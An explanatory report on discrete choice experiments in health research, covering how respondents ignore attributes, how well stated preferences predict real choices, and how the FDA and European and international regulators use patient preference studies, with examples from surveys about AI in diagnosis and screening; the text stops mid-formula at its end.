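Respondents in choice experiments don't always weigh every attribute on the screen. Someone with a dominant preference uses only one, and many others may ignore one or two. Economists call this behavior attribute non-attendance. Most analyses assume that people weigh every attribute, which can lead analysts to mistake an attribute that people didn't read for one that they didn't care about.

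Researchers can ask people what they ignored, track their eyes, or infer it from their choices.

### Asking people and watching their eyes

In *To pay or not to pay?*, Genie, Ryan and Krucien asked 517 people in the UK with chronic pain to choose between support programmes. The programmes differed in price, from £5 to £20, and in four other attributes, such as whether the advice fitted the person's situation. Afterwards, 10 percent said they had never considered the price, and between 3 and 6 percent said the same about each of the other attributes. These answers are easy to collect, but people may forget what they did, misunderstand the question or not want to admit that they ignored an attribute.

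Eye tracking can record which attributes respondents look at without relying on their memory. In their Aberdeen survey about GP appointments, Genie and Ryan tracked the eye movements of 51 people who saw five attributes, including price. They assumed that people take in information only when their eyes rest on it for at least 50 milliseconds. By that standard, respondents missed an attribute 5.9 percent of the time and the price 8 percent of the time. Two people accounted for 22 of the 49 missed prices, and without them the rate for price falls below 5 percent. The price was also last in every list, and an earlier eye-tracking study found that people tend to look from top to bottom.

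People who saw appointments with prices spent 22 percent longer looking at the other attributes than people who saw the same appointments without prices, so adding a price did not make them neglect those attributes.

People who answer an AI survey at home probably skip more than the Aberdeen participants, who sat in a laboratory and knew that a camera was following their eyes. People can also look at an attribute without using it. One person interviewed for the pain survey said "I didn't take any account of the cost", because they would pay for anything that helped, but an eye tracker could still have shown them reading every price.

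### Inferring it from choices

The third method uses a latent class model, which sorts people into groups that the analyst cannot observe directly. Each group ignores a different set of attributes. With the three attributes of the invented skin-cancer survey there are 2³ = 8 possible groups, from people who use everything to people who use nothing. For someone in group *q*, the utility of option *i* is

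*V*ᵢ = *a*₁*w*₁*x*₁ᵢ + *a*₂*w*₂*x*₂ᵢ + *a*₃*w*₃*x*₃ᵢ

where *x* is the level of an attribute, *w* is its preference weight, and *a* is 1 if the group uses the attribute and 0 if it ignores it. The logit formula turns these utilities into the probability of each choice. The probability of all the choices one person made is then

*L* = Σ π(*q*) × *P*(first choice | *q*) × *P*(second choice | *q*) × …

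where π(*q*) is the share of people in group *q* and Σ means adding up over all groups. A computer searches for the weights and shares that make everyone's choices most probable.

The number of groups doubles with each attribute. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, had six attributes and therefore 64 groups. To avoid estimating 63 separate shares, they estimated one probability per attribute and multiplied them. If *p* is the probability of using an attribute, the share who use accuracy and the doctor's check but ignore waiting time is

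π = *p*(accuracy) × (1 − *p*(waiting)) × *p*(check)

This assumes that respondents who ignore one attribute are no more likely than others to ignore a second, which is doubtful if tired respondents skip several at once.

Analysts need repeated choices from the same people to estimate such a model. Suppose 40 percent of people give a privacy guarantee a weight of 2.0 and the other 60 percent ignore it. When two tools differ only in the guarantee, 88 percent of the first group and half of the second choose the tool that has it, which makes 65 percent overall. The overall share would be the same if everyone gave the guarantee a weight of 0.63. Analysts can distinguish these cases if each person makes eight such choices. About 15 percent of people would choose the guarantee all eight times if 60 percent ignored it, but only 3 percent would if everyone gave it the same weight.

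The model also requires that an ignored attribute have a weight of exactly zero and that everyone who uses the attribute give it the same weight. Someone who cares only a little about privacy, with a weight of 0.1, would choose the guarantee 52 percent of the time, and eight answers are too few to distinguish that from choosing at random. Since the model allows only weights of 0 or 2.0, it will usually misclassify this person as ignoring privacy.

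A further assumption is that people ignore the same attributes in every question. Genie and Ryan cite an eye-tracking study by Spinks and Mortimer (2016) in which most people did not process the information the same way throughout. Question complexity was the strongest predictor of whether they skipped an attribute.

### Ignoring an attribute or caring little about it

In *Investigating Attribute Non-Attendance and Its Consequences in Choice Experiments*, Lagarde (2013) applied latent class models to the choices of health care providers in Ghana who were considering changes to clinical guidelines. Lagarde inferred that fewer than 3 percent of them considered every attribute, according to an abstract published by Imperial College London.

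In the pain survey, two methods gave very different results for the same respondents. Genie and colleagues sorted people into six groups by their choices, this time without fixing any weight at zero. Price had no statistically significant effect in two of the groups, which made up 55 percent of the sample, yet only 10 percent of respondents said they never considered it. People in these two groups also tended to say they would not buy even the programme they liked best, and the answers of someone who always refuses reveal little about the effect of price. But the researchers got similar results when they left out the buying decision.

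Genie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 55 percent may not have minded differences of up to £15. They also found that people who had recently paid for pain services were less likely to be in these groups, which suggests that others ignored the price because they didn't find it believable in a publicly funded system.

In a study of how doctors choose medicines, *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013) found that doctors' own reports of ignoring an attribute were a useful indicator of how common ignoring was. Their model let the probability that a doctor ignored an attribute depend on whether the doctor reported ignoring it, and let the weight given to an attribute vary among the doctors who used it.

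Arora and colleagues show how much that last change can matter. They asked 202 community health workers in Ethiopia to choose between jobs, then estimated the share who ignored each attribute in two ways:

| Attribute | Everyone who uses it has the same weight | Weights differ between people |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 100% | 0% |
| Workload | 83% | 68% |
| Effect on community health | 72% | 0% |
| Quality of the facility | 70% | 0% |
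| Training | 48% | 0% |
| Management | 22% | 0% |

The second model fits the choices far better, so most of the apparent ignoring in the first model seems to have been variation in how much people cared. Even the remaining 68 percent for workload is uncertain, because the published standard error implies a range from about a quarter of workers to nearly all of them.

Respondents can misunderstand an attribute even when zero percent of them ignore it. In the second model, the health workers preferred a salary 20 percent below average to an average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that some read quickly, saw "20%" and assumed it meant 20 percent above average.

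Respondents can also use an attribute but ignore some of its levels, as Erdem, Campbell and Hole (2015) found in *Accounting for Attribute-Level Non-Attendance in a Health Choice Experiment*. A model that allowed for this fitted much better and changed the estimates of willingness to pay. In an AI survey, someone might react to "AI alone" but ignore the difference between one specialist and two. A model in which people either use or ignore the whole attribute would misdescribe that person.

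### What ignoring does to weights and trade-off rates

Suppose 60 percent of respondents ignore privacy and the rest give it a weight of 0.50. An analyst who pools everyone will estimate a weight of roughly

0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

The exact figure is slightly lower because the logit formula is nonlinear. Forty percent of respondents have a preference two and a half times as strong as the pooled weight, which misleadingly suggests that everyone shares a mild preference.

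A trade-off rate can move in either direction. Pearce and colleagues estimated that Australian women would need their breast-screening results 21 days sooner to accept AI as triage (0.628 / 0.030). If 30 percent of the women ignored waiting time, the weight of a day among the others would be about 0.030 / 0.70 = 0.043, and the trade-off rate would fall to

0.628 / 0.043 = 15 days

This assumes that the women who used waiting time disliked triage as much as everyone else. If 30 percent had instead ignored the role of AI, the triage weight among the others would rise to 0.90 and the trade-off rate to 30 days. If the same 30 percent had ignored both attributes, the trade-off rate would stay at 21 days. All three corrected figures exceed the 12-day difference that respondents saw, so correcting for ignored attributes does not solve the problem of extrapolation.

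Whether 15 days is a better answer than 21 depends on why people ignored the wait. If they skipped it to save effort but would mind a real delay, 15 days may be a fair estimate for them too. If they don't care when their results arrive, no cut in the wait would compensate them for triage, and the 15-day estimate applies only to the other 70 percent. *Decision heuristic or preference?* (Heidenreich and colleagues, 2018) examines this distinction. Arora and colleagues cite it as evidence that mistaking a real preference for a shortcut can distort cost-benefit ratios, just as overlooking a shortcut can. Heidenreich and colleagues recommend eye tracking and think-aloud interviews, because neither models nor people's recollections can establish why people ignored an attribute.

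Estimates of willingness to pay can depend more on how researchers detect people who ignore the price than on whether they correct for them. Suppose a feature was worth £10 in a pooled analysis of the pain survey. If researchers using one detection method estimated that 10 percent of people ignored the price, the value among the rest would be about £9. If another method gave an estimate of 55 percent, the value would be £4.50.

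### Privacy in the Australian survey

In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce and colleagues found that privacy was the only attribute with no significant effect on women's choices. They compared using a woman's data only for her own care with two other uses of non-identifiable data. Using such data for research or better screening services had a weight of 0.000 (95 percent interval −0.082 to 0.081), and using it to improve the AI had a weight of 0.034 (−0.041 to 0.110). At the lower ends of these intervals, the average woman would wait only about three days longer to avoid the first use and one and a half days longer to avoid the second.

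Inattention alone is unlikely to explain weights this close to zero. If 60 percent of women had ignored privacy and the rest had disliked research use with a weight of −0.50, the pooled weight would have been about −0.20, well outside the interval. With the same dislike among the rest, at least 84 percent of women would have had to ignore privacy for the pooled weight to fall inside the interval. Pearce and colleagues' attention checks cannot rule this out, because a woman could pass the dominance test without reading the line about data.

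Indifference is a more plausible explanation. In earlier Australian focus groups, women raised data security but discussed it less than other concerns. The levels were also close together and vague: data "may" or "might" be used, with no mention of who would receive it. Privacy ranked first in Carroll and colleagues' survey on AI ethics, where a system's description either included a promise of secure data or didn't mention privacy.

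Women may also have disagreed with each other. In the smallest of Pearce and colleagues' three groups, women seemed to like research use and dislike use to improve the AI, but both results could be due to chance. In the other two groups, which made up 82 percent of the sample, every privacy weight was between −0.03 and 0.06.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding several pairs of programs that differ only in privacy, so that anyone who wants a reason to choose has to read that line. They would also show a random half of respondents a harsher privacy level, such as "the company may sell records with your name".

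| Explanation | Pairs that differ only in privacy | Harsher level in ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women don't care about privacy | Even split, with inconsistent answers | Little effect |
| Women care but skipped the line | Clear preference | Little effect |
| The original levels were too close | Nearly even split | Strong effect |
| Women disagree with each other | Even split, but each woman answers consistently | Depends on whether they agree about selling data |

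Testing for vagueness would take another version that says who gets the data and what they may do with it.

### Nearly half of Carroll's respondents

Carroll and colleagues sorted their 829 respondents into four groups. One group (13 percent) cared mainly about privacy, another (8 percent) cared mainly about avoiding harm, and a third (32 percent) gave moderate weight to most of the principles. The researchers call the remaining 47 percent "ethically disengaged". In this group, responsibility had a weight of 0.10 relative to solidarity, and no other principle exceeded 0.06. The researchers suggest that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think deeply about its ethics.

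The group's weights were so small that its choices were close to random. The model predicts a split of only 55 to 45 even between a system with the group's four favourite principles and one with its four least favourite.

But people with near-zero weights were not necessarily disengaged. Every system displayed exactly four principles, so the choices show only whether people preferred some principles to others. Someone who considers all 11 essential would have no reason to favour either system, and would end up in the same group as someone who considers all 11 worthless.

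People who clicked without reading would also fall into this group. The only attention check came at the start, before 11 rather similar choices. Chinese respondents were more likely than others to be in the group, but they were recruited through Credamo instead of Prolific, so the difference could reflect the survey panel as much as the culture.

The descriptions may also have been too vague to choose between. Responsibility may have stood out because its description included a more concrete promise, legal liability for malfunctions. It could also have stood out by chance. Even if all ten weights were zero, there would be roughly a 10 percent chance that at least one would look as significant as responsibility did.

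A simple test would offer respondents a choice between a system with four principles and one with only two of those four. People who value all the principles would choose the first, while people who value none would split evenly. To find people who weren't reading, researchers could include a system that openly sells users' data and see who picks it as often as the alternative. They could also give a random half of the sample concrete levels, such as the number of users whose data leaks each year. If fewer people in that half seemed to ignore the attributes, vague wording was probably part of the problem.

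The answer matters for Carroll and colleagues' advice. If the 47 percent clicked at random, their answers reduced all the weights by about the same proportion, and the overall ranking of principles still describes the people who paid attention. If they valued every principle equally, developers who gave sustainability and solidarity less priority would go against the wishes of nearly half the sample.

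### Making attributes harder to ignore

Researchers can also design surveys to discourage people from ignoring attributes. One method is level overlap, which gives both options the same level on some attributes. If two skin-checking tools are equally accurate, someone who would otherwise decide by accuracy alone has to consider the wait or the doctor's check. Overlap also leaves fewer differences to compare in each question.

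Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested this with 3,320 Dutch adults in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*. Respondents answered 21 questions comparing health states described by five attributes with five levels each. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five versions. In the versions with overlap, three of the five attributes were the same in both options. Some versions also used colour, either to highlight the attributes that differed or to show worse levels in darker purple.

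| Version | Dropped out during the choices | Consistency compared with the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.7% | |
| Purple shading | 9.8% | About the same |
| Overlap | 9.6% | 33% higher |
| Overlap and highlighting | 8.2% | 64% higher |
| Overlap and purple shading | 7.3% | 67% higher |

Shading kept more people in the survey with or without overlap, but it made their answers more consistent only when combined with overlap. Consistency here means the scale parameter.

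The lower dropout rate could make samples more representative. In the plain version, 55 percent of those who dropped out had a low level of education, compared with 32 percent of those who finished.

Jonker and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which overlap significantly reduced non-attendance. Their new experiment did not measure how many people ignored attributes, but its results are consistent with that finding, because overlap reduced the extra weight people gave to the first and last attributes in the list.

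When three of five attributes overlap, a question provides no information about how people trade off those three, so researchers may need more questions or more respondents. More consistent answers make up for some of the lost information. Jonker and colleagues think that overlapping three attributes out of five may be more than necessary, and that the best number is still unknown. Their survey was long and repetitive, so the gains from overlap may be smaller in an AI survey with eight or ten questions.

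Purple shading suits attributes such as accuracy, where everyone agrees which level is better. It would be a mistake for privacy or the role of AI, because showing "data used to improve the AI" in a darker shade than "data used only for your care" would suggest to respondents which answer to prefer. Highlighting the attributes that differ avoids this problem, but in the Dutch experiment it slightly increased the weight respondents gave to extreme levels and reduced the weight they gave to moderate ones.

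## Stated choices compared with real ones

The checks described so far compare a person's survey answers with each other. They can reveal careless or inconsistent answers, but not whether survey choices match those people would make about a real vaccine or AI system. Economists call this match external validity, and to test it, researchers have to compare survey predictions with what people actually do.

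### Predicting who takes up a service

Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, searched the literature up to August 2015 and found only eight health studies that made this comparison. Six had enough data to combine. They covered choices such as whether to have a newborn vaccinated against hepatitis B or accept a chlamydia test. These are the combined counts:

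| | Took up the service | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to take it up | 565 | 135 |
| Predicted not to | 73 | 71 |

The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 565 of the 638 people who took up the service, a sensitivity of 89 percent. They also correctly predicted the choices of 71 of the 206 people who did not take it up, a specificity of 34 percent. Quaife and colleagues' pooled estimates, which allow for differences between the studies, are almost identical, at 88 percent (95 percent interval 81 to 92) for sensitivity and 34 percent (23 to 46) for specificity.

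Predictions from the experiments were correct in 636 of the 844 cases. Predicting that everyone would take up the service would have been correct in 638.

The predictions contained some information. About half of the people predicted to refuse the service did refuse it, compared with a quarter of the whole sample. Predictions of uptake, which Quaife and colleagues consider more reliable, were right more often (81 percent of the time). But they added little, because 76 percent of the whole sample took up the service.

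High sensitivity is even less useful when few people want a service. In a Scottish study of heart checks in pharmacies, the survey correctly identified 36 of the 39 people who had the check. But it did so by predicting that 109 of 133 people would have one.

Quaife and colleagues also warn of selection bias. Two of the six studies had data on actual behaviour for only about a quarter of the people surveyed. If people who took up the service were easier to trace, the experiments would look more accurate than they were.

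### Where the 93 percent comes from

In their review of AI choice experiments, Zhang and colleagues write that the method has been shown to approximate real decisions, "correctly predicting more than 93% of choices". They cite *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed about 1,260 older Dutch people on flu vaccination and about 1,220 on bowel cancer screening.

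De Bekker-Grob and colleagues state clearly that the choice they predicted was hypothetical. Halfway through the survey's 16 choice questions, respondents answered an extra question designed to resemble the real decision, with information from the official Dutch leaflet and invitation. The researchers call correctly predicting answers to such a question a minimal requirement for external validity, because a method that fails to do so will also fail to predict real behaviour.

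The 93 percent also depends on the statistical model. These are the results for flu vaccination among people who chose between two vaccines and no vaccine:

| What the model included | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The vaccine's attributes | 51.5% |
| Also differences in consistency | 49.9% |
| Also personal characteristics | 81.7% |
| Also each person's own tendency to refuse | 93.6% |

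The percentages are the average probability that the model gave to each person's actual answer. Everyone answered the same extra question about the same vaccine, so the simplest model gave everyone the same 56.8 percent chance of accepting it. In fact 61.2 percent accepted, which produces the score in the first row:

0.612 × 0.568 + 0.388 × 0.432 = 0.515

The improvement to 93.6 percent came from information about the respondents, such as their attitude to vaccination and whether they had been vaccinated the year before. The last step used their answers to the other 16 questions, so part of the improvement came from predicting that people who kept refusing vaccines in the survey would refuse one more. This can be useful for forecasting, but it is little evidence that the survey correctly measured how much a vaccine's effectiveness or side effects mattered to people.

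The best score for bowel screening was 97.1 percent, but predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 92.9 percent of the time, because that share of respondents said they would take part. In other work, De Bekker-Grob and colleagues found that personal characteristics, especially people's general attitude and past participation, affected refusal of bowel screening much more than the features of the screening did.

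The team's next study, *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (2020), would have been a better source for the claim. De Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues compared survey answers with actual flu vaccination for 377 people and predicted 91 percent of individual choices correctly. This is good evidence that a survey can predict a familiar, repeated decision, although simply assuming that people would do what they said would have been right 87 percent of the time.

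### Newer tests

Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025; a different Zhang) updated the 2018 meta-analysis in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*. They found 14 studies and combined ten of them. Sensitivity was 89 percent, about the same as before, but specificity had risen to 52 percent (95 percent interval 32 to 72).

Much of that rise depends on the three studies led or co-written by de Bekker-Grob. Without them, specificity falls to 39 percent and sensitivity to 85 percent. One of the three is the 2019 study, whose hypothetical answers the meta-analysis counts as real choices.

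With only that study left out, the published counts give 1,657 correct predictions out of 2,132, or 78 percent. Predicting that everyone in each study would make the majority's choice would have been right 77 percent of the time. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows the majority's choice before a new service starts, but it shows that the experiments were not very good at distinguishing the people who would take up the service from those who would not.

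Predictions of total uptake have also had mixed success. In rural Tanzania, researchers predicted that 56.7 percent of women would give birth at home, and 60.8 percent did. But in a 2026 German study of bowel screening, *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, predicted uptake matched people's stated intentions and was much higher than actual uptake in Germany. The researchers recommend using their results to predict relative differences in uptake rather than its absolute level.

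*Predicted choice and acceptability of regimens for tuberculosis preventive treatment*, a study of people with HIV in Uganda, had no real treatment decisions to compare with its predictions. The researchers instead took some reassurance from a fixed hypothetical question, much as de Bekker-Grob and colleagues had in 2019.

Stated and real choices differ partly because people don't always do what they intend, and partly because other people influence real decisions. Zhang, Ho and colleagues describe a survey about prostate cancer treatment that researchers abandoned during testing because they could not ignore the influence of doctors and partners on patients' choices. Similarly, a patient who rejects an AI diagnosis in an online survey might accept it when a trusted doctor recommends it.

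### Why a correct forecast does not validate a ranking

Even a perfect forecast of uptake would not show that a survey had ranked the attributes correctly. Suppose two research teams study the skin-checking tool from the invented survey, this time with only two attributes. Both measure its utility from a basic version that is 80 percent accurate and has no doctor's check:

Team 1: *V* = 0.10 × (accuracy − 80) + 0.50 if a doctor checks

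Team 2: *V* = 0.02 × (accuracy − 80) + 1.30 if a doctor checks

Both teams give using no tool a utility of 0.5. A tool that is 90 percent accurate and includes a check has a utility of 1.5 in both models, so both predict the same uptake:

exp(1.5) / [exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)] = 73 percent

If the health service introduces this tool and 73 percent of patients use it, both teams can say that real behaviour confirmed their survey. But they disagree about everything else:

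| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of accuracy (80 to 95%) | 75% | 19% |
| Importance of the doctor's check | 25% | 81% |
| Uptake at 90% accuracy with a check | 73% | 73% |
| Uptake at 90% accuracy without a check | 62% | 43% |
| Uptake at 95% accuracy without a check | 73% | 45% |

Team 1 predicts that if accuracy rose by five points, the service could drop the doctor's check without losing any patients, while Team 2 predicts that it would lose more than a third of them. Researchers would have to observe choices about at least one more version of the tool to find out which team is right.

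Most of the validation studies looked at whether people accepted a single service, so they cannot settle this kind of disagreement. Zhang, Ho and colleagues found no study that tested whether trade-off rates matched real behaviour.

Quaife and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that, according to the wider literature on choice models, experiments are much better at showing the relative effect of different factors than at predicting absolute demand. Their meta-analysis did not test this claim, but it is plausible, because if people exaggerate their interest in every version of a service by the same amount, comparisons between versions will still be right. They also cite reviews, mostly of transport research, in which the median gap between hypothetical and real willingness to pay ranged from 25 to 300 percent.

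A Dutch study of hospital choice, described by Zhang, Ho and colleagues, came closer to testing the attributes because patients had several hospitals to choose from. The researchers predicted that 58.5 percent of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its high quality of care, but only 21.7 percent did. Most went to hospitals nearby. For cataract surgery, the researchers predicted that 53.6 percent would choose the high-quality hospital, and 34.4 percent did.

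One explanation is that people care less about quality, and more about distance, than they say. Another is that the survey told them how good each hospital was, while real patients may not have known or may have followed a referral. The survey could then be a poor predictor of what people do but still accurately measure what they would want if they were well informed. Both explanations matter for AI, since patients in a survey read an exact accuracy figure that they might never see in a clinic.

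### Testing stated preferences about AI

None of the 27 studies in Zhang and colleagues' AI review compared stated preferences with real choices. The evidence from vaccination and screening is only a rough guide to how well these studies would predict what people actually choose. Flu vaccine choices were predictable partly because many people had accepted or refused the vaccine before, whereas few people have ever had to choose between an AI that explains its diagnosis and a more accurate one that doesn't.

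A direct test would have people make the trade-off for real. In the original version of the invented survey, people would wait two and a half days longer to have a doctor check the result. A clinic could offer patients either the AI's result today or a checked result later, and vary the extra wait at random. If the survey was right, 57 percent should choose the check when it takes one extra day and 38 percent when it takes five, with an even split at two and a half days. The even split is the most useful prediction because it should stay at two and a half days even if real choices are more or less consistent than survey answers.

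Similar tests are possible for other attributes. A company could count how many users open an explanation when it takes ten seconds to load, or how many accept a less accurate version of an app to keep their data on their phone. These tests have their own weaknesses. People may skip an explanation because they are busy but still want it available when something goes wrong.

Overall participation would be a weaker test. Pearce and colleagues predicted that introducing AI too early would reduce attendance at Australian breast screening. If attendance stayed the same after a programme adopted AI, the prediction might be wrong, or women might not know that AI was reading their scans.

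### When the levels go out of date

Even a well-validated survey can become outdated if AI improves beyond the levels respondents saw. In the Australian breast-screening survey, the accuracy levels ranged from better than 75 percent of radiologists to better than all of them.

If every system a screening programme could now buy outperformed at least 95 percent of radiologists, the difference in utility between the most and least accurate systems would be only 5 × 0.022 = 0.11. The importance score of accuracy would fall from 17.4 to 4 percent, and accuracy would drop from third place to fifth, behind waiting time and how well the AI represents all women.

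If systems improve beyond a survey's top level, researchers have to extrapolate from its results. This cannot happen on the Australian scale, which ends at 100, but it can happen if a survey's best level for workload is "30 minutes saved" and a new product saves two hours.

Describing AI relative to doctors only partly solves the problem, because "better than 75 percent of radiologists" sets a higher standard once radiologists use AI themselves. The same words can therefore describe a different system a few years later. A survey that gives the number of cancers found and missed per 1,000 women would be easier to reuse, because researchers could compare new systems with the same numbers.

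People's answers can also change over time. In a Chinese study included in the AI review, respondents in 2017 would pay most for a diagnosis by AI and a clinician together, at US$2.24. In 2020 the highest value was US$0.26, for one percentage point of accuracy, so the combined diagnosis must have lost almost nine tenths of its value. The value of a minute saved fell by a similar proportion, from 9 cents to 1 cent. When unrelated features lose value at the same rate, the most likely explanation is that the weight on price rose, not that people changed their minds about AI. The coronavirus pandemic also began between the two surveys, so it is hard to say how quickly such results would normally become outdated.

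Repeating a whole survey every year would be expensive, and some questions stop being useful. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a 2026 review, recommends that researchers stop asking people to redesign products whose main features are already fixed and instead study how to deliver those products. This advice is harder to follow for AI, because a hospital may fix the role of its doctors for years while the software they supervise changes every few months. Researchers could keep the questions about oversight and update the accuracy levels, provided they repeat some of the old levels to distinguish changes in preferences from the effects of changing the survey.

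## How health agencies use choice experiments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has considered patients' stated preferences in decisions about medical devices for more than a decade. Software that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device, so a company that wanted to sell the hypothetical skin-checking tool in the United States could submit results from a preference survey along with its accuracy data.

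In March 2026, FDA replaced its main guidance on patient preference surveys, which dealt mostly with device approval. The new guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), covers a product's whole life, from permission for a clinical study to enforcement once it is on sale. The guidance is not binding, and companies don't have to submit preference data. According to *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making*, an FDA web page for companies and patient groups, including such data does not change any review standards.

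### What a survey adds to a clinical trial

A survey can estimate the trade-offs people would accept, but not an AI tool's clinical effects, which a trial can measure. Suppose a trial shows that an AI tool finds 8 more skin cancers per 1,000 people than doctors do alone, but also sends 30 more healthy people for a biopsy. If a survey shows that people would accept up to five unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found, they would accept 8 × 5 = 40, so the tool looks worthwhile. If different wording had lowered that rate to three, they would accept only 24, and the tool would no longer look worthwhile.

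In its older guidance, *Patient Preference Information* (2016), FDA explained that patient preferences are most useful when no treatment is clearly best for everyone, when the evidence is uncertain, or when patients disagree with each other or with their doctors. It gave the hypothetical example of a knee implant that helps patients in severe pain more than other patients. If a survey showed that the benefit to patients in severe pain exceeded the minimum they would accept for the risks, FDA might approve the implant for them alone. If the implant did not meet the legal standard for any group of patients, FDA would not approve it.

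### Weight-loss implants and dialysis at home

The FDA sponsored a choice experiment with more than 500 people with obesity. The attributes included how much weight a device would take off, how long the loss would last, and the risk of death. The researchers found that a substantial share of respondents would accept the risks of a surgical implant if they lost enough weight. According to a talk by FDA health economist David Gebben, which has the same title as the 2026 guidance, the agency considered the study when it assessed an obesity device it later approved. The agency also had clinical evidence, so we can't tell from the approval what it would have decided without the survey.

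Preference data influenced an FDA decision about home hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the patient's blood. Complications are rare but serious, so a caregiver or trained partner had to be present. The manufacturer studied the preferences of 142 patients and found that some would accept the extra risk of treating themselves alone. FDA then cleared the device for use without a caregiver (Hogan Lovells, *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, 2026).

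The researchers used the threshold technique rather than a choice experiment. This technique changes one feature of an option step by step until the person's choice changes. Someone who would use a machine alone at a risk of 1 in 10,000, but not at 1 in 1,000, has a limit between those two numbers. The method finds each person's limit without estimating preference weights, though the first risk a person sees could act as an anchor.

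If half of a random sample of only 142 accepted the risk, the 95 percent interval would extend about 8 percentage points either way. But FDA only needed to know that a fair number of informed patients wanted the choice, because it was adding an option and patients who disliked the risk could still have someone with them. A breast-screening programme that replaces a human reader with AI changes the service for everyone unless it keeps an alternative, so it would need a more informative survey to establish how many women object and how strongly.

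Preference studies can also influence what a trial measures. Hogan Lovells describes a survey of parents that established the main measure of effectiveness in a trial of ear tubes for children.

Such cases are still uncommon, at least for drugs. FDA's *Assessment of the Use of Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), prepared by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, examined the reviews of 315 new drugs and biological products approved between February 2021 and December 2025. In 230 of them, reviewers mentioned data on patients' experiences, usually patients' own reports of their health. Only three of those 230 reviews (1.3 percent) mentioned a preference study by the manufacturer. This count probably misses some of the influence of preference studies, because FDA staff said the studies can help companies choose a trial's outcome measures years before the final review.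 The count also leaves out most devices, but Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, says FDA has made only limited use of preference data for those too.

### International and European guidance

Drug regulators and companies are writing a shared guideline through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). They endorsed a draft in November 2025, which FDA published in the United States as *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E22 Guideline* collects responses for the group revising the draft. ISPOR's *ICH E22*, a conference session description, gives 2027 as the expected date of the final version.

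Under the draft ICH E22 guideline, companies could use preference studies to choose a trial's outcome measures, decide how large an improvement must be to matter to patients, or judge whether patients would accept a drug's risks. In a presentation for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), *ICH E22 guideline on general considerations for patient preference studies*, Pignatti stresses that the studies are not mandatory and do not replace data on efficacy and safety.

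Doctors' preferences cannot replace those of patients either. A company that followed the same principle for AI could use Lewandowska and colleagues' survey of radiation therapy professionals to find out whether staff would welcome the software, but not to show what patients want.

EMA also assesses research methods through a procedure called qualification. In 2022, it gave a positive opinion on a framework for designing, analysing and reporting preference studies, submitted by the European research project PREFER. PREFER also offered advice on choosing a method and gave details of five quantitative ones. In a document for the procedure, EMA lists the number of attributes and levels among the design decisions for choice experiments, alongside the burden on patients. The opinion covers the general framework and does not approve the levels in any particular survey, so a company still has to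 justify the levels it chooses.

Health technology assessment bodies instead advise on whether a health service should pay for a product. In England, NICE mainly compares a product's cost with the health it provides, measured in quality-adjusted life years, where one year in full health counts as one. Choice experiments can help set the values on such a scale, as in Lim and colleagues' Dutch survey of health states. But a preference for AI that explains its diagnosis does not change the calculation unless the explanation improves health or saves money. A committee could still consider that preference in its discussion.

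### What the agencies recommend about levels

Gebben reports that companies often asked FDA which attributes and levels to include. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, the agency answered in 2026 that it may give little weight to a study that omits a key benefit or risk, or whose attributes don't match what the clinical trial measures. It also advised companies to leave out attributes that are irrelevant to its decision, such as cost. FDA is therefore unlikely to be interested in the US$79 that Australians would pay for AI that assists clinicians, although a hospital setting its fees might be.

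The international draft recommends that the range of levels at least cover the values expected in clinical studies, for both the new treatment and the one it is compared with. Both FDA and ICH advise against extrapolating beyond the levels shown.

Several AI surveys would be hard to use under these rules. If a trial found that an AI was less accurate than doctors but much faster, a hospital could not use the Danish or Singaporean results to decide whether patients would accept it, because neither survey included such a system. The advice against extrapolation would also rule out the Australian estimate that women would need their results 39 days sooner to accept AI alone.

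In 2016 the FDA recommended numbers over purely verbal descriptions, absolute risks over relative ones, and both positive and negative wording where possible. For the last point, it cited an experiment in which more people chose lung cancer surgery when told it had a 90 percent survival rate than when told it had a 10 percent mortality rate. By these standards, "somewhat better than a physician" is too vague, and "better than 75 percent of radiologists" leaves out how many cancers the AI finds or misses.

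The agencies say much less about how to detect the effects of design. ICH warns, in almost the same words FDA used in 2016, that respondents may recode numbers as "low", "medium" and "high". It tells researchers to minimise this problem but proposes no experiment to measure it. The draft mentions the number of levels only as one reason a study may need a larger sample, and does not warn that extra levels can make an attribute look more important.

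Some designers of these AI surveys had good reasons for their choices, and they were not writing for drug regulators. But Ploug's and Carroll's teams used their results to give broad advice to policymakers and developers. A health regulator usually has a narrower question about a particular product and can compare the survey's levels with trial data. A government that wanted to use an AI survey in the same way would first have to specify the systems it was choosing between.

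### Complete reporting and sound design

In 2016, the FDA pointed researchers to three good-practice reports from ISPOR, the health-economics society. The first, from 2011, is a checklist for a whole study. The second, from 2013, explains how to choose the combinations of levels that respondents see, and the third, from 2016, covers statistical analysis.

Techniques like those in the 2013 report help researchers estimate weights precisely from a limited number of questions. Precision doesn't guarantee a relevant range, however, and the two goals can conflict. For a pair of options that differ only in accuracy, the amount of information an answer gives about the accuracy weight is

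information = (difference in accuracy)² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

where *P* is the probability of choosing the more accurate option. With the Australian weight of 0.022 per point:

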